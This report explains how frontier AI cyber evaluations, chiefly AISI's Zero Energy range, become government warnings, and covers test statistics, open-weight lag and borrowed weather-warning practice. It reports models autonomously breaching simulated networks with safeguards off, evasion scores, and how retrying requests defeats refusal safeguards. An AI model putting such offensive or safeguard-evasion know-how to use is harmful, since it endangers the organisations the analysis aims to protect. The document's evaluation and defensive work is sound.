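# Turning frontier AI capability evaluations into warnings that organisations act on

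## What capability evaluations, warnings and advice are

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. Governments and AI companies run them on frontier models, the newest and most capable ones. The tests that matter most for organisations' security measure how well a model can break into computer systems. When a new model does much better than its predecessors, public bodies have to decide whether to tell hospitals, banks, councils and ordinary firms about it, and what to ask them to do.

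In 2026 they had to decide this many times, most recently on 1 December, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had solved "Zero Energy", its hardest cyberattack test. The same day, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the country on computer security, told organisations to reassess their risk.

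### Who runs the tests, and how

Some tests give a model a single task, such as finding a flaw in one program. Others use a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model must attack from start to finish. The testers give the model a starting point and a goal, let it work without human help, and repeat the run several times. They count the runs that reached the goal and note how far the others got.

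AISI is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a series of ranges that the institute built in consultation with the NCSC. An earlier range, "The Last Ones", imitates an attack on a small and weakly defended company network. Zero Energy is harder because its network had been through a security design review and the builders did not plant a way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and access checks that a company applies to a model in public use. The result therefore measures what the models can do without safeguards, which may be much more than a member of the public could get them to do.

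In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does similar work. AI companies also test their own models, and often publish their results first. Anthropic, for example, gave the first public account of the hacking ability of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026.

Security agencies rely on these tests mainly because they can give warning before a new kind of attack does harm, whereas victims can report it only afterwards. On 15 April Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) told organisations to prepare for misuse of frontier models, while stating that it had no indication of any misuse so far. CSA's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) therefore relied on reports of what the models could do.

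The other reason is AISI's independence. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, UK ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) said that AISI gives the government an independently verified assessment. Agencies abroad also use AISI's assessments. When the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's counterpart to GCHQ, wrote its first notice about Mythos, it had only Anthropic's claims to rely on. Its second notice (ASD, 2026) drew on AISI's assessment, which it called the first independent assessment of the model. The weakness of this arrangement is that if several countries rely on one institute's range, a mistake in that range affects all of them.

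### The chain from test to action

A good test result protects people only when somebody changes a computer system because of it. There are seven steps between the result and the change, and each can fail in a different way.

| Link | What has to happen | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Testers run the model and record how far it gets | The range is too easy, or too unlike a real network |
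| Judgement of risk | Analysts work out which organisations the result matters to | They read a score as a forecast of attacks, or forget the limits of the test |
| Decision to warn | An agency chooses whether to warn, when and how loudly | It warns too late, or so often that people stop listening |
| Message | Writers turn the judgement into words | Readers cannot tell whether it concerns them or what to do |
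| Receipt | The right person in each organisation reads it and believes it | It stays in an inbox, or reaches someone with no authority |
| Action | The organisation changes something | It lacks the staff or money, or cannot interrupt a service |
| Check | Somebody finds out whether the change took place and helped | Nobody measures, and the issuer learns nothing for next time |

The Mythos warnings show how much can change in the early links. Kendall and Jarvis wrote in their letter that AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. Two weeks later, ASD summarised AISI's test and wrote that the model was not dramatically better than earlier ones on individual tasks, and that the advance was in chaining those tasks into a whole intrusion. ASD also reported that the simulated networks had no active defenders or alerting, and that the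 model often got stuck where the network was more complex. The ministers left these limits out. Both summaries can be true, but a company director who read only the letter would have been more alarmed than one who read only the Australian notice, and would have known less about which defences still worked.

Money and staff matter more towards the end of the chain, because better wording will not help a water company that lacks the means to act on a warning. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an industry appeal, acknowledges that security teams have long been short of resources, above all in critical infrastructure, and asks governments to fund essential services that lack the staff or budget to act.

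Issuers find checking whether recipients acted the easiest step to leave out. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, did plan for it. Writing for Ofcom, Natalie Black told operators of essential services that she expected them to follow NCSC advice on frontier AI, and that Ofcom would be in touch to take stock of their progress. Without some follow-up, an issuer that finds a hospital has not updated its software cannot tell whether the hospital missed the warning, disbelieved it or lacked the means to act, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

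### Hazard, exposure and kinds of warning

Weather forecasters and disaster planners divide risk into parts, and the same division works for computer attacks. The *hazard* is the thing that could do harm, such as a storm with gusts of 80 miles an hour or a model able to break into company networks. *Exposure* is what the hazard could hit, such as a caravan park on a headland or a hospital's remote-access system that anyone on the internet can reach.

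*Susceptibility* is how much harm the hazard would do to whatever is exposed. A caravan fares worse than a brick house in the same gust, and a hospital that has never practised working without its electronic records fares worse when it loses access to them than one that practises every year. Risk researchers often call this "vulnerability", but in computer security that word means a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, so a separate word avoids confusion.

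A capability evaluation measures only the hazard. Tests on a cyber range don't show AISI which hospitals have left old equipment online, or how long those hospitals could cope without it. Someone else has to supply that information, and the kind of warning that results depends largely on whether anyone does.

A *standard warning* describes only the hazard, such as "Gusts of 80 miles an hour on Saturday." *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gave general readers another example when it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. An *impact-based warning* describes what the hazard is likely to do to the people who receive the warning. For the gusts, it might say that falling trees will probably block the coast road and cut power to the villages along it. An invented AI example would tell clinics that they could lose their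 appointment records for several days if they have a particular type of unpatched remote-access system. The industry appeal is partly impact-based, since it names hospitals and water treatment plants as being at risk, but it does not describe what an attack would do to either.

Warnings also differ in how long they apply. *Standing advice* is guidance for a lasting change in the level of risk, and has no end date. For example, a council might tell people on a flood plain to keep a flood plan and store valuables upstairs. An AI example is *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), in which the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged leaders to cut unnecessary connections to the internet, install updates faster and rehearse for incidents.

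An *alert* concerns a specific danger and has a start, an action to take and an expiry. One example is a wind warning that runs from six on Saturday morning until midnight and tells drivers to keep off exposed bridges. The closest familiar equivalent in computer security is a notice like NCSC's *Exploitation of vulnerabilities affecting Citrix NetScaler ADC and Citrix NetScaler Gateway*, which urged UK organisations to deal promptly with flaws in two products because attackers were already using two of the flaws. A similar AI alert would tell the owners of a named product that attackers were using a model against it this week, which function to switch off, and when the agency would review the instruction.

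### The warnings of 2026

Between April and December 2026 governments and companies issued at least ten prominent warnings about AI and computer attack.

- **9 April, Australia.** Two days after Anthropic's announcement, ASD (2026) published web guidance for businesses of all sizes and for government.
- **15 April, United Kingdom.** Kendall and Jarvis, the technology secretary and the security minister, addressed their open letter to business leaders.
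- **15 April, Singapore.** CSA issued a technical advisory to organisations, with measures to take immediately and others for the longer term.
- **23 April, New Zealand.** New Zealand's NCSC's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) offered guidance in two parts: questions for senior leaders to ask their security teams, and technical steps for network defenders.
- **30 April, Australia.** ASD followed up with its second notice, for the same readers as the first.
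- **1 May, United Kingdom.** Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote the blog post NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, about a coming rush of software updates. SQ Magazine's *NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave* gives the date, and Computer Weekly quotes Whitehouse's appeal to "all organisations".
- **22 June, Five Eyes.** Six agency heads signed the three-page statement to boards and executives.
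- **27 August, industry.** The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among more than 100 signatories of the open letter on OpenAI's website, which addressed every organisation as well as governments. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reported it that day.
- **3 November, United Kingdom.** Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, reported a fresh warning with an appeal to operators of critical infrastructure to invest more. A news release from the same month, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, put AI-powered attacks on that infrastructure within two years.
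- **1 December, United Kingdom.** Peter Haigh's blog post, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, addressed all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* dates it to the day of the Zero Energy result.

The evidence behind these warnings improved quickly in the first month, but the advice changed much less. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses to take the steps already recommended against traditional threats, and the Five Eyes agency heads wrote that the actions they listed "are not new, but are now urgent". Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) called the agency heads' statement light on details.

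The Five Eyes heads wrote that the timeline "is not years, it is months", which is the language of an alert. But neither their statement nor the Australian, Singaporean and New Zealand guidance gives an end date or a point at which readers could stand down, so in form they are all standing advice. A security manager who took the urgent tone literally would have been on an emergency footing since the spring.

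### How an AI warning differs from a storm warning

Weather services have issued public warnings for far longer than security agencies have issued warnings about AI, so it makes sense to borrow from their methods. But weather and AI behave differently as hazards, which limits how much can be borrowed.

Unlike a storm, which passes, AI capability has so far only gone up. Kendall and Jarvis reported AISI's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. Taken at face value, that is an eightfold rise in a year instead of a little under threefold. The hazard also spreads beyond the company that built the model. ASD noted that by the end of April, researchers had reproduced many of Mythos's techniques for finding software flaws with cheap open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall those files once they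 are public, so an agency that warns about a model's general ability cannot expect to issue an all-clear. Particular dangers do pass, for instance when a manufacturer fixes a flaw and the owners install the fix. This suggests reserving alerts for particular dangers and using standing advice for the rise in capability behind them.

People also direct this hazard. Attackers, as Kendall and Jarvis put it, "go where defences are weakest", and they can read a public warning as easily as defenders can. Defenders can also use the same models. ASD cites a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that Mythos had found 271 flaws, which Mozilla then fixed in a single release. Unlike a weather forecast, a published test result may change the hazard it describes, because it may encourage some attackers and may also prompt firms to close the gaps first. The agency therefore cannot treat the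 chance of attack as settled before it decides what to publish.

Finally, nobody has a long record for calibrating these warnings. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of gales finds out the next day whether they came, and after a few hundred such forecasts can check whether gales followed about seven times in ten. No model had completed even The Last Ones before April 2026, and most warnings since then give no date by which anyone could judge them. The NCSC's two-year horizon for attacks on infrastructure is an exception, which observers can check against events in November 2028, but it is only one forecast. If operators heed it and the attacks fail for that reason, the warning may well look like a false alarm.

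## Working out what a test result means for organisations

To get from a test score to an organisation's risk, an analyst first works out what the test measured and how strong the evidence is. The analyst then adds facts that no test contains, such as who can get the model, whom those people want to attack, and the state of the target's systems. Zero Energy is a useful case for both steps because its scores were about as clear as scores can be, yet its set-up still left many questions unanswered.

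### The Zero Energy result

Zero Energy imitates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The builders did not deliberately include a way in, so a model could succeed only by finding unintended weaknesses.

AISI tested three OpenAI models on it. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, reached it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, though it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

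The newer Astra model also needed less time and money to succeed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the median successful run lasted 15.4 hours and used $168 of model time, while for GPT-6 Astra the figures were 42.6 hours and $429. The five hours reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Its median successful run took about three times as long and cost about three times as much. Some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares passing a test with making one, and doesn't show how a human attacker would have done.

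AISI paid most attention to how the models went about the task. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do in its ranges before. This bears on OpenAI's rating of its own models. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" cyber threshold if the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, start to finish, from only a general goal. AISI said its results support the rating, mainly because of the second condition.

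### Which way the limits cut

Several features of the test made success easier than it would be in a real attack. The safeguards were off. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching or responding, so the runs could not show whether a model would escape detection, keep its access or do real damage. A misconfiguration by the testers also let the models reach more of the internal network at the start than AISI had planned. The models still had no login details, but AISI says they in effect began as an attacker who already had a foothold. According to Thesis9, AISI plans to run the next version separately from outside and inside the network.

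Other features may have made the test harder, or could have made it either harder or easier. The models had no internet access. The network had no cloud systems or real users, and it was smaller than most company networks, so there were fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", which describes the models' ability rather than the threat to real companies. A successful run proves that a model has the ability in that setting, but a failed run might have succeeded with better instructions or more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). AISI had seen this in April, when models kept getting further on The Last Ones as the testers raised the limit towards 100 million tokens. The Zero Energy scores can therefore only understate what the Astra models could do inside Zero Energy. Because so many conditions favoured the models, however,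 the scores may well overstate what they would do to a bank with security staff on shift all night. The misconfiguration also means that the floor applies only to moving through a network from a foothold. AISI has yet to measure how often the models would get in from outside.

### What a dozen runs can and cannot settle

For comparison, the earlier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling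 Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. The model finished The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

These are small numbers of runs, and a standard calculation shows how much room they leave. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra has a true success rate *p* on Zero Energy, meaning the share of runs it would solve if AISI repeated the test for ever. If the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes in 12 is *p*¹². An exact 95% interval keeps every value of *p* except those that would make a result this extreme come up less than 2.5% of the time. The lower limit therefore solves *p*¹² = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.74. The same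 method applied to the other results gives these intervals:

| Range | Model | Runs solved | True rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

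Chance is not a plausible explanation for the Astra models always succeeding and GPT-5.6 Sol never doing so. Even if Sol had failed only three runs, such a complete split between it and GPT-6.2 Astra would occur once in 455 times if the two were equally able. The rise from 3 to 6 out of 10 between the two versions of Mythos Preview is much weaker evidence of a real improvement. Two equally able models would differ by at least that much in over a third of such comparisons, and a warning that Mythos had "doubled its success rate" in a few weeks would rest on only three additional successful runs.

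But sampling error is a smaller problem than having tested only one network. The interval of 74% to 100% estimates how often GPT-6.2 Astra would solve Zero Energy under the same conditions. A hospital or a bank wants to know how often the model would get through networks like its own, and for that AISI has a sample of one. AISI designed Zero Energy, but even if it had been picked at random from all company networks of its type, one success on one network would be compatible with the model beating anywhere from 2.5% to 100% of them. Running the test another hundred times on Zero Energy would narrow the 74% to 100% interval but not this wider one.

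Results from a different tester suggest how much the choice of test matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation by Irregular, a company that specialises in testing AI models' hacking ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's single-skill tasks in network attack and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, a far smaller difference than the all-or-nothing gap on Zero Energy. On tasks that involve avoiding detection they scored 52% and 51%, so the new model had hardly improved at the one skill that Zero Energy did not test. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This conclusion and AISI's statement about a "hardened target" can both be true if the two organisations mean different things by "hardened". An official who had read only one of these statements would brief a minister quite differently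 depending on which one it was.

Real networks can also be easier to attack than the test. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, in most cases by basic means. An organisation with neglected systems may be easier to attack than any test AISI now builds.

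### How fast the hazard is growing

A single result goes out of date quickly, so AISI also tracks a trend. It gives models a set of short, self-contained attack tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need, and works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length frontier models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI said it could not yet tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

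With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task grows almost sixfold in a year. Leaving any one model out of the calculation gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the "four months" in the ministers' April letter was slightly faster than AISI's published range. Other groups get similar answers. METR, a research non-profit, finds a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks. The safety research firm Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for attack tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

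The agreement supports the direction of the trend, but the exact pace is less certain because AISI's set contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable. It says that without the limit, success rates are so high that it couldn't calculate a task length.

For organisations, this matters mostly for timing. If an agency takes four or five months to turn a test result into sector guidance, the length of task the best models can complete will have about doubled before the guidance arrives. That doesn't mean attacks or losses will have doubled, and nobody has published a way to convert task length into either.

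### Who can use such a model, and when

On the day of the Zero Energy announcement, few people could have repeated the result, because OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals only to approved security users, whom it monitors. Everyone else gets the version with the usual safeguards. OpenAI says that when it tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

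That is a large improvement, but the refusal rate per request doesn't show what share of attackers the safeguards stop, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts are not actually independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers risky. A whole attack also takes many requests, each of which has to get past the safeguards. An analyst can reasonably say that the safeguards greatly reduce the number of capable attackers, but nobody outside OpenAI has the data to say by how much.

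Open-weight models remove this barrier. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test. The strongest open-weight model in this field before it, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the attack tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. So the date that matters for most organisations is when an open-weight model can first do what the Astra models did in November.

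AISI estimates that open-weight models usually trail frontier models by four to five months on short, single tasks and by about seven months on whole ranges, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports. GLM-5.2 alone accounts for most of the difference. Z.ai released it in June 2026, and on short tasks it matched Opus 4.6, which came out in February. On The Last Ones it matched only Opus 4.5, which came out the previous November. It seems to have caught up faster on individual skills than on combining dozens of them, although AISI cannot tell whether it falls short on hacking skill or on long-range planning. AISI considers the seven-month estimate weaker because it comes from fewer scenarios. It also notes that nobody tuned the open models for the tests, so both figures may slightly overstate the delay.

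Seven months is the more relevant figure for a warning about the takeover of entire networks, because ranges test that kind of task. Four or five months fits better for a warning about attackers finding flaws in a product. Even within one range, the estimated lag depends heavily on the measure used. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, and Moonshot released it 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the range. But Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, about level with the 16 that Opus 4.6 had managed, which puts it five months behind. Its average was also far below the 28.5 steps of the best American models.

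Counting four to seven months from GPT-6.2 Astra's launch in mid-November gives a window from mid-March to mid-June 2027. Counting from the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which came out earlier and also solved the range, would bring the window forward. The jump in ability since April could push it back, because AISI measured these delays on open-weight models that had not yet had to match that jump. The window is good enough for deciding when to review a warning, but too uncertain to publish as a deadline.

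### What attackers want and what it costs them

A model's ability to break into networks threatens an organisation only if someone uses it to attack. In its annual review, the NCSC does not expect AI to change whom hostile groups target, or why. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls it unlikely that AI will fundamentally change attackers' goals, and highly likely that it will make them faster and more efficient and let them work at greater scale. An organisation that criminals already had reason to attack should therefore expect more attempts. An organisation that was too small to justify a week of a skilled attacker's time may now be worth attacking.

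The reason is the low cost of running the models. In AISI's tests, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a cheaper and weaker open-weight model. Even if a real company were so much harder to attack than Zero Energy that one success took ten runs at $168 each, the model would cost under $2,000. Ransom gangs can afford that, but they are still limited by the work that comes afterwards, such as negotiating with victims and moving the money, which the range tests don't measure.

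For most of the year, evidence from actual attacks lagged behind the tests. By late September, there had been no rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes. On 3 November, when the NCSC's chief executive warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, experts had still not observed a matching increase in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. These statements appear to conflict, but they may simply count different things, since attackers can switch to AI without the total number of attacks rising much, and victims often report late.

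*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the November account, which is more useful to an analyst than the size of the rise. The attackers used ready-made software with either cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC thought good standard practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. So the harm organisations suffered in the autumn came from models well behind those in the headlines, used against targets that were already easy to attack.

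### What the target adds

Exposure differs enormously between organisations, and a severity label alone is a poor guide to it, because a serious flaw on a machine that nobody can reach is a small risk. Markovic (2026), in *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded once an AI agent checks*, describes research in which an AI agent re-examined 9,967 cloud security problems rated "high". It changed the grade of 75% of them, and about half of its verdicts depended on evidence from outside the affected system. The agent will have got some verdicts wrong, but even a large error rate would leave many organisations with a list of urgent problems that mostly aren't urgent for them. An agency writing to thousands of organisations has even less information about each one than the scanner that flagged these problems had.

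Detection matters as much, and the evidence on it currently favours defenders. The NCSC described the AI-driven activity it had seen as noisy and easy to detect, but warned that future tools might be stealthier. This and the flat scores for evasion in Irregular's tests suggest that an organisation still has an advantage over the models if somebody watches its network at night, and a smaller one if it only collects logs. The Last Ones doesn't penalise models for setting off alarms, so its scores can't show how large the advantage is.

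Susceptibility depends least on AI, since no improvement in the attacking model changes how long a clinic can run on paper.

### A worked example with two organisations

Some arithmetic helps to show how these pieces combine. **All the numbers in this example are invented for illustration.** Take a group of clinics with old equipment and no security staff of its own, and a bank with a team on duty around the clock. For each, four inputs determine the chance of at least one serious break-in over a year:

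- *n*, the number of serious AI-driven attempts, which depends on access, cost and intent;
- *f*, the chance that an attempt gains a foothold, which depends on exposure;
- *g*, the chance that the model gets from the foothold to its goal if nobody responds, which is the part that a cyber range measures;
- *u*, the chance that the defenders fail to stop it.

If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 1 − (1 − *f* × *g* × *u*)ⁿ. For the clinics, each attempt has a 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.80, or 6.4%, chance of success, so four attempts give a yearly chance of 23%. For the bank, each attempt has a 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.12%, chance, so ten attempts give a yearly chance of 1.2%. The table below changes one input at a time from the low end of its range to the high end, keeping the others at their middle values.

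| Input | Clinics: middle value (range) | Yearly chance across the range | Bank: middle value (range) | Yearly chance across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n*, attempts a year | 4 (2–10) | 12% to 48% | 10 (4–25) | 0.5% to 3.0% |
| *f*, foothold | 10% (3–30%) | 7% to 57% | 2% (1–5%) | 0.6% to 3.0% |
| *g*, model reaches its goal | 80% (50–95%) | 15% to 27% | 30% (5–80%) | 0.2% to 3.2% |
| *u*, defenders fail to stop it | 80% (60–95%) | 18% to 27% | 20% (5–50%) | 0.3% to 3.0% |

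For the clinics, exposure affects the estimate most. The model's ability hardly matters, because models that could handle a weakly defended network existed well before Zero Energy, and *g* cannot go above 100%. If the clinics closed half of their ways in, their yearly chance would fall from 23% to 12%. For the bank, the model's ability affects the estimate most, because the uncertainty was about what a model can do against a well-built network.

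The rankings depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so different ranges could give a different order. Whatever the ranges, when inputs are multiplied together, the one with the greatest proportional uncertainty contributes most to the uncertainty in the result. For a badly defended organisation, that input is unlikely to be the newest model's ability.

The same figures show what the news of 1 December might change. Suppose an analyst had put *g* at 60% for the clinics and 5% for the bank before the result, and raised them to 80% and 30% after it. The bank's yearly chance rises sixfold, from 0.2% to 1.2%. The clinics' rises by less than a third, from 18% to 23%, but that is an increase of five percentage points, compared with one for the bank. NCSC wrote that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", and in this example it does. But the bank has learned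 that its safety margin is smaller than it thought, while the clinics have much the same urgent problem they had in November. They need separate messages, because a single one would have to leave out what each most needs to hear.

Susceptibility widens the gap between the clinics and the bank. If a break-in stops normal work for 15 days at the clinics and 3 days at the bank, the expected loss is about three and a half working days a year for the clinics and less than an hour a year for the bank.

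The formula treats attempts as independent, but attackers who all try to exploit the same weakness will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the clinics' chance of a successful attack would be 6.4% for the year, regardless of the number of attackers. The results also vary widely with the inputs. The clinics' yearly chance is 2% with all four inputs at their low ends and 96% with all four at their high ends. For the bank, the range is 0.01% to 40%. A model like this can help identify which fact to find out next, but its probabilities are too imprecise to trigger a warning on their own. This matters for any agency that hopes to set its alert levels by a numerical threshold.

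### Published risk models

SaferAI, the non-profit that tested GLM-5.2's refusals, has made the most thorough public attempt to do this. Its *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out nine risk models, each for a different type of attack. Each model splits the attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. To connect these factors to test results, SaferAI asked human experts what a given score on two public sets of hacking tasks would imply for each factor, and used language models as additional experts. A simulation then combined the estimates and carried their uncertainty into the final result.

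This is better than a single invented number per input, and it lets critics point to the step where an estimate looks wrong. The weakest step is from test score to real-world effect, which rests on judgement. Language models asked to act as several experts have learned from much the same text and may share the same errors, so adding more of them can make an estimate look firmer than it is. Task sets also become less useful once the best models solve nearly everything in them, as they now do with AISI's short tasks, because the score stops rising while ability continues to grow. The record of AI-driven attacks is also still too short to check the outputs against.

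SaferAI estimates the harm from a type of attack across all its victims, which suits a government deciding how strictly to regulate a model, but a water company would still have to work out its own exposure.

Measures from the testing institutes stop earlier in the chain. CAISI combines many tests into one scale, on which 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. The scale allows a fair comparison between models, but it measures only hazard. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold likewise describes what a model can do and doesn't estimate who would use it or against whom. An agency that treated either as a risk level would leave out every factor from access to susceptibility.

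### An evidence summary for a warning body

An evaluator who can't give a probability can still present the evidence, keeping measurements separate from judgements. A page for Zero Energy might look like this.

| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network with no planted route, in 12 of 12 and 11 of 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. | Measured by AISI |
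| Firmness of the score | On this network, a true success rate of at least 74% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% for GPT-6 Astra | Calculated, 95% interval |
| Conditions that helped the models | Safeguards off, no team responding, extra internal access at the start by mistake | Reported by AISI |
| Not tested | Getting in from outside, escaping an active security team, cloud systems, networks with real users | Reported by AISI |
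| Evidence pointing the other way | GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, and was no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection | Measured by Irregular |
| Who could do this now | Approved users of the less restricted version, and anyone who defeats OpenAI's safeguards | Judgement; number unknown |
| When many more could | March to June 2027, if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind | Projection; weak |
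| Seen in real attacks | A marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, using cheaper models and familiar weaknesses | Reported by the NCSC |
| Whose risk changed | Well-defended organisations: a large proportional rise from a low level. Poorly defended ones: a smaller proportional rise from a high level. | Judgement |
| What the warning body must add | Which sectors have systems open to the internet, who monitors their networks at night, and how long they can work without them | Not available to the evaluator |
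| Review | When AISI reports on the two separate starting points, when an open-weight model solves Zero Energy, or on 1 March 2027, whichever comes first | Proposed |

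## Describing consequences: the evidence from weather warnings

After reading that summary, the warning body still has to find out which sectors are exposed and how long they could cope. Weather services have been collecting the same kind of information for more than a decade, because people often stayed in danger despite accurate forecasts of wind and rain.

### Why forecasters began to describe damage

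When Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines in 2013, the national weather agency had issued accurate and timely warnings of heavy rain and wind, and the government had activated its emergency plans. Yet many people left late or stayed, partly because they did not know what a storm surge, the seawater that a cyclone drives ashore, would do to their towns. *To act or not to act* (Weyrich, 2020) takes this account from experts whom the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN weather agency, sent there afterwards. The WMO suspected that some people die in such storms because they cannot judge their own risk from a weather forecast.

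The United States had learned much the same lesson two years earlier. On 22 May 2011 a tornado killed nearly 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, where many residents did not realise how much danger they were in. *Verification and Analysis of Impact-Based Tornado Warnings in the Central Region* (Obermeier and Anderson, 2015) reports that the disaster led the central region of the National Weather Service to rethink its tornado warnings. Forecasters began adding a line on the expected damage, with the tags "considerable" and "catastrophic" for the worst storms. They had used the phrase "tornado emergency" informally since 1999. The service formally introduced it in 46 forecast offices in 2014, as part of the same programme, and later extended it to the whole country (Wolff, 2025).

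In its guidelines, the WMO asks weather services to state the expected effects of the weather as well as the weather itself. United Nations University's *What is impact-based early warning and why does it matter* gives an example in which forecasters replace "50 millimetres of rainfall expected" with a warning that low-lying neighbourhoods will probably flood and roads may become impassable, and ask households in flood-prone areas to prepare to evacuate. Like this one, many impact-based warnings add both a description of impacts and an instruction, so if more people respond, it is hard to know which addition made the difference.

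To write such a warning, a forecaster has to know which neighbourhoods are low-lying, who lives there and which roads they depend on. Police and fire departments usually know this better than meteorologists do. Weyrich lists the need to coordinate with them as one reason most weather services had kept to standard warnings. A forecast of damage can also be wrong in its details, and a service that tells people what to do may seem paternalistic.

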